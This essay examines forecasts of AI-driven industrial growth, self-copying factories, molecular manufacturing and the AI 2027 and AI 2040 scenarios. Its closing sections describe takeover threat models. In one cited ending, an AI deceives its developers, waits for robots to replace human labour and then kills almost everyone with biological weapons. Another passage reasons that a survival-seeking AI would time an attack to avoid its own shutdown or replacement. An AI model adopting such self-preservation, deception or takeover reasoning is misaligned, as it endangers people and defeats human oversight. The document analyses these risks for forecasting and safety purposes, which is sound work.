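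Forethought extends the curves until robots use 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That would power 10¹⁴ humanoids at 100 watts each, a billion times as many as people have made so far. The doubling time falls from a year to a few days on the slowest curve, to a few hours on the middle one, and to less than a second on the fastest. No factory could copy itself in less than a second, so at least the fastest curve must flatten long before robots use that much sunlight. The assumed energy supply of 10,000 terawatts is also generous, since Binder's solar panels would supply only about 6,000 if they covered all the land on Earth.

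Construction delays would slow the acceleration much earlier. If new factories and equipment take six months on average to start producing, making them 100 times as productive would shorten the doubling time from 1.3 years to seven weeks. Without the delay, the same improvement would shorten the doubling time from one year to less than four days. Forethought also warns that growth could stall if some other necessary equipment improved more slowly than robots.

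### Why small machines copy themselves faster

In a 1959 speech, the physicist Richard Feynman suggested building ever smaller machine shops. Mechanical hands would make hands a quarter of their size, which would make hands a sixteenth of the original size, and so on. Freitas and Merkle quote his view that the laws of physics do not rule out "maneuvering things atom by atom".

If every part of a lathe were a fifth as long but moved at the same speed, the cutting tool would cross the workpiece in a fifth of the time. The lathe and the parts it makes would each weigh 1/125 as much, so the lathe would produce its own weight in parts five times as fast. Small objects also have more surface area for their weight, so they can take in materials and lose heat more quickly.

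The engineer Carl Feynman works through an example in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*. His machine is a metal box one metre across that contains robot arms and machine tools at a fifth of normal size, controlled by an AI in a data centre. He estimates that a human machinist would need about a year to build a full-sized machine shop. The small tools work five times as fast and run around the clock, which saves another factor of four. He allows a factor of two for clumsiness, so the box copies itself in

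365 × (1/5) × (1/4) × 2 = 36.5 days

or about five weeks. The first box can make only small parts, but it can build a slightly larger box, which can build a larger one still. Since small boxes copy themselves fastest, the quickest way to get many large machines is to multiply the small ones first and scale up at the end.

The estimate of a year is rough. It comes from the price of machine tools, and Carl Feynman checked it with one professional machinist. More importantly, each box needs a delivery of steel castings, lubricant and about a kilogram of "vitamin parts", the electronics and other parts that it can't make. Early designs for space factories also depended on vitamin parts from outside. A billion boxes would need about a million tonnes of these parts.

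Several of the machines needed for those deliveries don't shrink well. A small furnace loses heat too quickly, so Carl Feynman guesses that a steel mill has to melt at least a cubic metre at a time. One such mill could supply about 15,000 boxes. Small machines need electric motors that are larger relative to the rest of the machine. Chip plants already print features a few billionths of a metre wide, and a smaller building would not make them print faster. Making a kilogram of steel also takes the same amount of energy whether it goes into a small machine or a large one.

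Commenters thought Carl Feynman was underestimating the electronics. One also argued that manufacturers use plastic parts and carbide cutting tools because they are cheaper, so a machine restricted mostly to steel would waste effort on everything it made. Feynman accepts some inefficiency in exchange for faster copying, which makes sense in an economy with very high growth.

### Bacteria, fruit flies and rats

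Forethought uses living things to estimate how fast machines might eventually copy themselves. Populations of some bacteria double in hours. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Forethought considers flies and rats more relevant than bacteria because they have brains and can behave in more complex ways. The self-copying machines it envisions would first multiply and then, by instinct or on an AI's instructions, start building more complex equipment. It concludes that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks.

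A fruit fly has a big advantage over a factory because the yeast and fruit it eats already contain most of the complicated molecules it needs. In this respect, it resembles a robot factory that assembles motors and chips bought from suppliers. The flies can keep doubling only if their food supply doubles too.

Plants are a fairer comparison, because they build themselves from light, air, water and minerals. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, can double in about two days, so ready-made food does not explain all of biology's speed. But duckweed only makes more duckweed, without separating aluminium from oxygen, drawing copper wire or printing chips. An industry that did those things would need extra equipment, which would also have to double.

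Organisms also grow this fast only briefly. If a single *E. coli* bacterium and its descendants kept dividing every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but bacteria soon run out of food.

Biology shows that something very complicated can copy itself in days. This is much weaker evidence that a whole industry could do the same, unless AI learned to design organisms that did much of the industry's work, such as growing building materials.

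### Drexler's molecular factories

Molecular manufacturing would shrink machines to the size of molecules. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed it in 1981. According to Freitas and Merkle, he argued that once people could design proteins, they could use them to build devices with every atom in a chosen place. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil describes the proposal as a combination of Richard Feynman's and von Neumann's ideas. Drexler's machine would gather atoms and fragments of molecules, much as von Neumann's picks its parts out of a lake.

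In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift about until they happen to collide. Drexler's machines would control where they meet.

1. A tool holds a small reactive molecule, such as a pair of carbon atoms.
2. A robot arm moves the tool to a chosen point on the workpiece.
3. The arm presses the two together until a bond forms.
4. The arm pulls the tool away, leaving the new atoms behind.
5. Larger arms join the finished pieces into bigger ones.

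In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined a machine of about a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second, and so could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) calculates the strength, friction and speed of molecular gears, bearings and arms, and puts the doubling time of a complete production system at less than 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). Szabo (1994), in *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing*, explains that this speed depends on how freely the arms can move and how often they can repeat a movement. An arm a millionth as long, moving at the same speed, can swing back and forth a million times as often.

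Self-copying is essential to the plan because one arm placing a million atoms a second would need 1.6 trillion years to make a kilogram of diamond. If the arms could copy themselves every 17 minutes, then after 54 doublings, or 15 hours, there would be enough of them to make the kilogram in an hour. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* points out that such tiny devices would be hard to use directly, so its design combines many of them into one factory.

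All these numbers assume that the arms can carry out the reactions, which is what Drexler's critics deny.

### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and enzymes

The best-known critic was the chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize. In 2001, he argued that a machine's fingers would be too fat, because they would be made of atoms, so too few would fit around a reaction to control it. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off. Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers. Each tool would carry a molecule already bonded to its tip, and the reaction itself would transfer that molecule to the workpiece.

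In letters published in 2003, Smalley answered that controlling a reaction takes more than pressing molecules together: "You need something very much like an enzyme." Enzymes are proteins that speed up and guide reactions. Smalley argued that they need water, so a factory using them could not make metals or silicon crystals. Drexler replied that his factories would use neither enzymes nor water, and that their tools would guide reactions by holding molecules in position.

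Freitas and Merkle respond to Smalley by pointing to the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins by joining small molecules in a set order. Ribosomes have neither the "fat fingers" problem nor the "sticky fingers" problem, so those problems can't rule out every kind of molecular assembly. But ribosomes make flexible chains in water, which Smalley had accepted was possible, so they don't show that a machine could build diamond in a vacuum.

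The blogger bhauth gives more detailed objections in *Grey goo is unlikely*. At room temperature, molecules shake so violently that positioning an enzyme would be like using a 3D printer while someone shook it. Enzymes also have to change shape to work, so attaching them to a rigid arm would not keep them still. Without liquid, small parts would clump together. Placing carbon on diamond requires a high vacuum and ingredients reactive enough to destroy any enzyme. bhauth argues that if a machine still needed enzymes to prepare its materials and energy, the arms would add little to what a living cell can already do.

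One commenter replied that bhauth considers changes one at a time, while a good design might combine several, such as operating in a vacuum and using electricity instead of energy-carrying molecules. Biological machines could handle the fast growth, while dry machines could make products that cells cannot. This reply works better for a factory than for a free-living machine the size of a bacterium, because a factory could have large vacuum pumps and purified ingredients and wouldn't have to compete with bacteria for food.

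The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed molecular manufacturing in 2006 at the request of Congress and did not take a side. It concluded that theorists could do the calculations, but nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that molecular factories would achieve. It recommended funding research that could connect the theory to experiments.

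### Ten months with a diamond surface

Freitas and Merkle led the Nanofactory Collaboration, the most direct attempt to build such a factory. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by the blogger and computational physicist titotal, describes its history. The collaboration began in the early 2000s and planned to have many molecular tools working in parallel by 2023 and commercial factories by 2030.

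Almost everyone involved worked on theory. In one study, researchers simulated a tool placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. The pair bonded easily to the surface, but as the tool pulled away, taking the pair with it required less energy than leaving it behind. A tool with a silicon tip failed every time, and one with a germanium tip failed four times out of five. In a later, more advanced simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe. Only an experiment could show which simulation was right.

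The one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, worked on diamond, but the collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing a single carbon atom on it. To check whether a tool has placed anything, researchers need images that show individual atoms, and after ten months the team had only a few blurry ones. Whenever the microscope's tip lost its shape, the researchers had to move it to a metal sample, repair it and move it back. They switched to silicon, where they used a tip to flip an atomic-scale switch by mechanical force.

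Other groups have had more success at moving atoms. In 1990, researchers at IBM spelled the company's initials with xenon atoms, and in 2003 another team moved silicon atoms using force alone. Chemists have built a molecular arm that picks up another molecule and puts it down elsewhere when they change the acidity of the liquid. But Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet used a microscope tip to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure. The encyclopedia article *Molecular assembler* notes that nobody has built an artificial assembler.

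Drexler's original route, through proteins and similar molecules, has gone much better. Researchers fold DNA into boxes and flasks, and one team used a DNA device against tumours in mice. AI models such as Claude can now design proteins that attach to a chosen target. This is useful for building a first molecular machine, but attaching to a target is far simpler than carrying out a series of controlled reactions.

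### Could a superintelligence skip the experiments?

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could develop molecular manufacturing quickly with little laboratory work. In his scenario, which *Contra EY* quotes and disputes, the AI designs proteins on a computer and has a laboratory make them. The proteins assemble into a simple molecular factory, which builds better machines. If this worked, the AI could skip most of the years it would otherwise spend building mines, steelworks and robot plants.

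*Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, accepts that experiments would hold back even very fast minds, but argues that such minds would learn more from each experiment and run more of them at once. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down* adds that experiments at small scales can be extremely fast because the distances are short.

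The reaction may take less than a millionth of a second, but the Nottingham team spent its ten months preparing surfaces and repairing tips. Such work is titotal's main reason for expecting long series of experiments, since people or robots have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and work out what went wrong. He guesses that molecular factories are at least 60 years away at the current pace of research, if they are possible at all. He expects advanced AI to speed this up, but by less than its enthusiasts think. Commenters objected that his evidence comes mostly from human researchers with little money, so it is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do.

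The two sides disagree mainly about how far simulation can replace trial and error in chemistry. Physicists know the equations that govern chemical reactions, but solving them exactly takes far too much computing. If each electron can be at any of 1,000 points, describing 28 electrons together takes 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Even a superintelligence could not do this calculation on an ordinary computer, so it would have to use approximations. The computing time for one common approximation rises with the cube of the number of electrons, so a system ten times as large takes 1,000 times as long. For a standard high-accuracy method, the time rises with the seventh power, so the larger system takes ten million times as long.

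Small errors matter because a reaction's speed is proportional to

e^(−E / kT)

Here E is the energy barrier the molecules have to cross, and kT measures the energy of their random motion. At room temperature, kT is about 0.026 electronvolts, so an error of 0.1 electronvolts in the barrier changes the predicted speed about 50-fold.

A designer could still succeed by leaving a safety margin, as bridge engineers do. If the barrier to an unwanted reaction is 1 electronvolt higher than the barrier to the intended one, the unwanted reaction is about 10¹⁷ times slower. Even if the simulation overestimates that gap by 0.3 electronvolts, the unwanted reaction is still hundreds of billions of times slower. A superintelligence might be very good at finding reactions with margins this large. But a simulation covers only what its designer includes, and a damaged tip or an impure ingredient can ruin a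 reaction however large its margin.

AlphaFold can quickly predict the shapes of the proteins biologists care about, even though theorists had shown that predicting protein shapes could take impractically long in the worst case. Similarly fast methods may exist for molecular machines, but an AI would have no archive of successful reactions between tools and diamond surfaces to learn from.

Suppose building the first factory takes 50 steps and no one tests any of them beforehand. If each step has a 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all 50 work is only 0.5 percent. That chance rises to 61 percent if each step is 99 percent reliable, and to 95 percent if each is 99.9 percent reliable. Claude's protein designs have a success rate of about 20 percent, which is far too low to skip testing. Testing 30 designs in parallel would almost always produce at least one that worked, but Yudkowsky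 expects a superintelligence to need very little laboratory work of this kind. If each of the 50 steps depended on the one before and took two weeks to test, testing them all would take almost two years, even with only one round per step.

Nobody seems to have published a serious estimate of how much AI would shorten this work. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* asks how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive with a large number of human-level AIs, or with AIs that worked a hundred times faster. The only such public analysis it found was Binder's study of solar power, which excludes molecular manufacturing.

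*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that a superintelligence may not need Drexler's machines, because large self-copying machines, or combinations of machines and living things, would have similar practical effects. They would probably take more than a few days to double in number, but this might not matter much. If Carl Feynman's boxes really doubled every five weeks, and the supply of steel, electronics and power kept up, they would multiply more than a thousandfold in a year.

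## The order of events in the main scenarios

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought propose a sequence of three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots replace the workers, and factories run and expand without people. The third is molecular manufacturing, which uses very small machines that copy themselves. Each stage lasts until it reaches a limit. People can only work so efficiently, which makes robots worth developing, and large machines can only be built so quickly, which makes smaller ones attractive. They expect the first stage to give way gradually to the second, with people keeping the tasks they do best relative to robots.

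In the main scenarios, physical growth starts after AI has begun to improve rapidly, because physical work is harder to automate. AI research covers a fairly narrow range of tasks and takes place entirely on computers, while physical work is more varied and happens in places where more can go wrong.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect physical growth to be slower, for two reasons. First, robots improve more slowly than AI. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI software doubles at least every year, while they guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency. These ranges overlap, so the second reason is stronger. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but a company with a perfect robot design would need years to build millions of robots.

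*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, compares how quickly the numbers of AI workers and robots could grow. Davidson's best guess is that AI doing its own research would fit three years of progress into one. The number of AIs that a given set of chips can run has been tripling every year, so three years of progress in one would turn 10 million AI workers into 270 million. If the number of robots doubled yearly, 10 million robots would become 20 million in the same time.

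The article contrasts this software-led scenario with a slower view, more common among economists, in which better algorithms alone achieve little. In that view, chips and robots drive most of the growth, and AI, science and production speed up together over 5 to 20 years.

### From automated research to a robot economy

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario in which software advances fastest. In it, an AI built by OpenBrain, a fictional American company, takes over AI research during 2027. The story then splits into two endings.

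In the first, OpenBrain keeps racing against China despite signs that its AI is deceiving it. By mid-2028 the AI has been thinking at 200 times human speed for six months, the equivalent of a century. The United States and China set up special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and the usual rules don't apply. People who lost their jobs to AI build the factories, following instructions on phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. In mid-2030, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

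In the second ending, OpenBrain pauses and rebuilds its AI so that people can follow its reasoning. By February 2028 the AI outperforms top experts at nearly every task, and the company then starts buying car factories. A tenth of American car plants could make 100,000 robots a month, and the company expects to reach a million by mid-2028, counting vehicles and assembly equipment. The pause doesn't delay the robots, which are commonplace by 2029. By then people also have fusion power and cures for many diseases.

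The physical events in both endings depend most on how quickly people can convert existing factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that conversion would be about five times faster than in the Second World War because superintelligent AIs would manage it, but they call this figure very uncertain. If all the robots were humanoids, making a million a month would require 24 times the world's current output of precision reducers. Denain and Rivière thought a 10- to 30-fold increase was possible by 2030, so the scenario requires a similar increase about two years sooner.

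Once the robots exist, the zones could double their production in about a year on their own, and faster by trading with the rest of the economy. One piece of evidence offered for this is a comparison between the weight of Tesla's Shanghai plant and the weight of the cars it makes. If the plant weighs as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, it weighs about 600,000 tons. It produces 1.5 million tons of cars a year, so it would make its own weight in cars in about five months. But the plant buys its steel and many of its parts, and it doesn't produce steelworks or mines, so the comparison is weak evidence of how fast a whole economy could copy itself.

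The timetable after 2028 is harder to defend. By early 2030, robots and factories in the first ending fill every zone and large parts of the ocean. If production doubled once a year from the end of 2028, it would be only slightly more than twice as large by then. According to the scenario, machines might eventually spread like algae and double twice a day. Production would have to grow nearly that fast within about a year of the first mass-produced robots.

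### What the authors have revised

Kokotajlo and several of his co-authors moved the default date for the full automation of AI research from 2027 to 2030 in their next scenario, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026).

The change in date reflects whose forecast the team chose to illustrate more than a change of mind. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave even odds of it happening by 2027 when work began on the first scenario. Thomas Larsen, who led the second, gave even odds for 2030 when work began on that one. By the time the first scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was already 2028, and his co-authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. In a 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo put the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028.

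### A boom before superintelligence

The second scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026. Its main storyline, Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Hamamoto, five of the scenario's authors put the chance of governments following the plan at 3 to 15 percent.

In Plan A, the economic boom comes before superintelligence, the reverse of the usual order. The United States and China agree in 2029 to pause training new models and to inspect each other's data centres. Training restarts in 2030 under shared rules. By 2035, AI at least matches the top experts in every field, and the two countries stop making it more capable until researchers learn how to make it trustworthy. They allow work towards superintelligence to resume only in 2040.

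Rapid economic growth begins with little delay. Hamamoto reports that the American economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, gives slightly more than 80 percent a year from 2033 to 2039. At 80 percent, output doubles about every 14 months and grows about 61-fold in seven years.

Governments hold growth down to this pace. They confine AI-run industry to special zones and let the production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States limits the number of robots to 80 million, and companies pay around $200,000 for each permit. The reviewer thinks this price is too low, and Binder's figures support that. A $30,000 robot that saves $720 a day would pay for itself and its permit in ten and a half months, so companies could afford to bid much more.

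The growth figures look too high for an economy under such restrictions. Binder estimates that today's production methods, after allowing for consumption, could double physical output no faster than every 1.2 to 2.2 years, and physical output can grow much faster than GDP. Plan A's GDP doubles slightly faster than that, which would be possible only if AI had already greatly improved production methods. The reviewer expects 30 to 60 percent growth, still far above the 3.8 percentage points a year that AI adds on average in RAND's simulations when it can replace every worker.

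The timing of the boom in Plan A is also a problem. The economy grows by half in 2032, when AI and robots do only about 20 percent of all work by value. In the GATE model, which makes generous assumptions, growth passes 20 percent when AI can do 30 percent of tasks. The two shares measure different things, but Plan A seems to get much more growth from less automation.

Critics also object that Plan A depends on untested robotics. It requires robots that can build and run power stations, mines and chip plants by the early 2030s, and some tasks that sound simple, such as folding sheet metal, are very hard to automate. The usual reply is that robotics isn't a separate risk, because an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots. Binder adds that the general methods behind language models already work well for handling objects. This argument is reasonable for the AI that Plan A describes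 in 2035, but the boom starts three years before AI matches experts in every field. In late 2026, the best language model succeeded in 41 percent of attempts on one set of real-robot tasks, so Plan A requires several years of rapid progress in robotics before AI at that level is available.

### An economy that doubles in months

The independent researcher Carl Shulman expects even faster growth. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes AI that first speeds up research on AI and chips and then works out how to control robots. After that, the number of people no longer limits production. He thinks the machine economy could double in well under a year, and that this transition is more likely than not to begin within 20 years.

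He estimates that an Nvidia H100 chip, which costs about $30,000, performs about as many calculations as a human brain. If the chip could do work worth $100 an hour, it would pay for itself in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of running continuously. Building new chip plants would raise the cost. The chip maker TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plants and equipment worth about $100 billion. To recover that $100 billion in one year, TSMC would have to charge about 2.4 times as much, and a chip would still pay for itself in a month.

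As with robots, a short payback time is a reason to build more chips, but it isn't a doubling time. Work worth $100 an hour today would also become much cheaper once millions of AIs offered to do it, so Shulman's estimate applies best to the first chips, when skilled AI labour is still scarce.

For Shulman's argument, AI as good as the best people would be enough, as long as factories could keep making more of the machines that run it. He therefore isn't worried that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in tasks such as weather forecasting.

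The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that complicated organisms usually reproduce more slowly than simple ones, so a whole economy might take years to double. Shulman replied that large animals grow slowly partly because they have to find food. Within six weeks, farmed chickens with unlimited food become far heavier than wild adults. This only partly answers the objection, since the feed comes from farms and mills that the chickens don't have to build. Shulman also argued, more convincingly, that a company can copy a trained AI in full, whereas every person has to spend years learning.

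Shulman expects limits on natural resources to end the growth, above all the Earth's ability to get rid of heat. Capturing 5 to 10 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would provide about a million watts per person, or roughly 10,000 terawatts in total. Each person's share could run 10,000 robots as efficient as a human body. Balbi and Lingam's formula implies that the Earth would warm by nearly 6 °C if all of this energy were extra heat. Solar panels would add less heat, but it could still become a problem before energy use reached Shulman's figure.

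### A century of progress in a decade

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also of Forethought, focus on technology rather than output, and argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. 80,000 Hours compares this to making every discovery of the 20th century between 1900 and 1910, so that penicillin, the computer and the internet would all arrive within two or three elections.

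The world has about 10 million scientists. The 270 million AI workers in the earlier example would outnumber them 27 to 1, or by more than 100 to 1 in working hours if the AIs never stopped. If the long decline in drug research continued, a hundredfold increase in effort would not be enough to sustain a tenfold speed-up through a century's worth of new drugs. The last of them would take about 330 times today's effort at that pace. According to the article, AI scientists would also soon be limited by their lack of hands, which would make robots the most profitable thing to build. Mathematics could make a century's progress before drug research had the laboratories it needed.

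The table puts these scenarios next to Amodei's forecast for biology and medicine.

| Scenario | What comes first | How fast | Main limits | Assumptions added or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Better AI, then AI-directed workers | First doubling of robots in about a year | Time to build robots and factories | Adds a stage in which people do the physical work |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Automated AI research | Robot economy doubles in a year or less from 2028 | Equipment and transport | Adds very fast conversion of factories and little resistance |
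| AI Futures Project | A US–China deal, then expert-level AI and robots | Just over 80% growth a year from 2033 | Permits for robots and computing | Adds lasting cooperation; drops superintelligence until 2040 |
| Shulman | Automated research on AI and chips | Doubling in months | Natural resources and waste heat | Drops the need for superhuman insight |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI researchers in every field | 100 years of technology in under 10 | Experiments and equipment | Drops the need for self-copying factories at first |
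| Amodei | AI researchers in biology | 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 | Experiments and clinical trials | Adds many independent discoveries; drops self-copying factories |

### Leads between countries

The faster economies grow, the further behind a short delay leaves a country. If two countries start at the same size and follow the same growth path, but one starts L years earlier, its economy will be 2^(L/d) times as large as the other's, where d is the doubling time in years.

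| Doubling time | Advantage from a 6-month lead | Advantage from a 2-year lead | Lead needed to be 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.02 times | 1.07 times | 200 years |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 4 times | 10 years |
| 3 months | 4 times | 256 times | 2.5 years |

80,000 Hours warns that countries which hold back could face rivals 10, 100 and then 1,000 times their size. If its rivals doubled in size every year, a country that held back would take a decade to fall 1,000-fold behind, which gives it plenty of time to change its mind. If they doubled every three months, it would have only about two and a half years.

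The ratio between the two countries' economies stays the same unless one grows faster than the other. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed to both scenarios, gives the example of the United States growing at 150 percent a year and China at 100 percent. If their economies started at the same size, the American one would be nine times as large after ten years. Plan A's shared limits and monitored zones are meant to prevent such a gap.

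But a lead in AI may not become a lead in production. American companies make the strongest AI models, but Chinese companies make nearly all humanoid robots. A country two years behind in AI but with four times as many robot factories would start level with the leader. Production also grows slowly in the early years. If the first doubling takes four and a half years, as in Binder's model of the transition, a two-year lead gives an advantage of only about 36 percent.

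Even a fourfold advantage in production might not decide a conflict between countries with nuclear weapons. A country that saw itself falling behind might also attack before the gap grew. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, China considers war for this reason. Shulman thinks a deal is possible, because each side would probably dislike being helpless more than it would enjoy being dominant. He thinks the two sides should negotiate before either knows who is winning.

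### More chips and power for AI

Robots that build power stations and chip plants also make it possible to run more AIs and train better ones. Those AIs can then improve the robots and plants.

Shulman suggests judging the strength of this feedback by how much revenue grows when computing power doubles. In the past, doubling the world's computing power increased the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling, because computers could do few of people's jobs. As AI replaces more workers, he expects each doubling of computing power to bring at least one doubling of revenue. 80,000 Hours reports that the leading AI companies have been increasing their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold, which is roughly 1 to 1.5 doublings of revenue for each doubling of computing power. This fits Shulman's prediction, but better algorithms and a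 growing market also raised revenue, and a few young companies may not be typical of the industry.

Timing determines how much the feedback matters. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, superintelligence arrives before the new factories, so robots can't help create it. In the slower scenarios, where AI needs far more chips to improve, factory output could determine how fast it does.

In Plan A the feedback becomes a danger because computing power keeps growing while the deal holds back AI's abilities. By 2034 the world has the equivalent of 60 billion H100 chips. Kokotajlo warns in the interview with Rodriguez that if the deal collapsed, countries would resume the race with perhaps 10 to 100 times as much computing power as they had when they stopped. The plan therefore puts new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival can destroy them without killing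 many people. The LessWrong review expresses less concern about a faster race, because researchers would have spent the intervening years learning how to make AI safe.

### States that no longer need workers

Workers lose bargaining power in two steps. Office workers lose it first, when AI can do their jobs but still needs people for physical work. Manual workers are then scarce, so their pay should rise. Once robots can replace them too, the economy and the government can run without most people's labour.

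Kokotajlo and colleagues compare such a state to a poor country with huge oil fields. The state gets almost all its revenue from AI companies, so it no longer depends on taxing its citizens' wages. Kokotajlo worries that governments would have less reason to care about people who are "just mouths to feed". An army of robots would remove another check, because human soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup.

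People can keep political power without working, though. Pensioners in rich democracies receive a large share of public spending, partly because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions, and its government still relies on citizens to staff it and defend the country. Norway's example shows that wealth from a single source needn't destroy a democracy, but not what happens when a state doesn't need its people at all.

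Plan A tries to protect people with a citizen's dividend, which companies fund by buying permits for robots and computing power. Hamamoto reports that it pays each American adult $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million by 2035, in 2025 dollars. By 2038 only 17 percent of Americans have jobs. People in other countries receive an average of $1,200 and later $9,000, which Plan A calls a concession to political reality. Only Americans can vote for the governments that set the dividend, so even this hopeful plan supports the worry that people without leverage get much less.

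### An AI that still needs human hands

Forethought expects faster industrial growth to let a hostile AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many ways of taking over involve controlling factories and robots. Until it has them, such an AI depends on people to run power stations and replace broken chips.

In the first ending by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the AI waits to attack until robots have taken over production. By the end of 2027 it could probably attempt a coup, but people still have the advantage in physical strength, including nuclear weapons, and might manage to switch it off. It loses very little by waiting, since it plans to spend ages colonizing space.

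A slow industrial expansion might give people more time to notice the danger, but the extra years would help only if somebody had good reason to be suspicious and enough power to act. In the same story, people probably have their last chance to keep control in December 2027, well before the first large robot factories. By then, senior officials trust the AI's advice and can't imagine working without it. People later build the factories willingly, for high pay.

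An AI could also do great harm without being able to replace people. The weapon in the story is biological, and making it would take a laboratory rather than an industrial economy. An AI that wanted to survive would have a reason to wait until robots could maintain its data centres, because destroying humanity before then would also destroy the AI. That reason would be weaker if the AI expected its developers to replace it within months.
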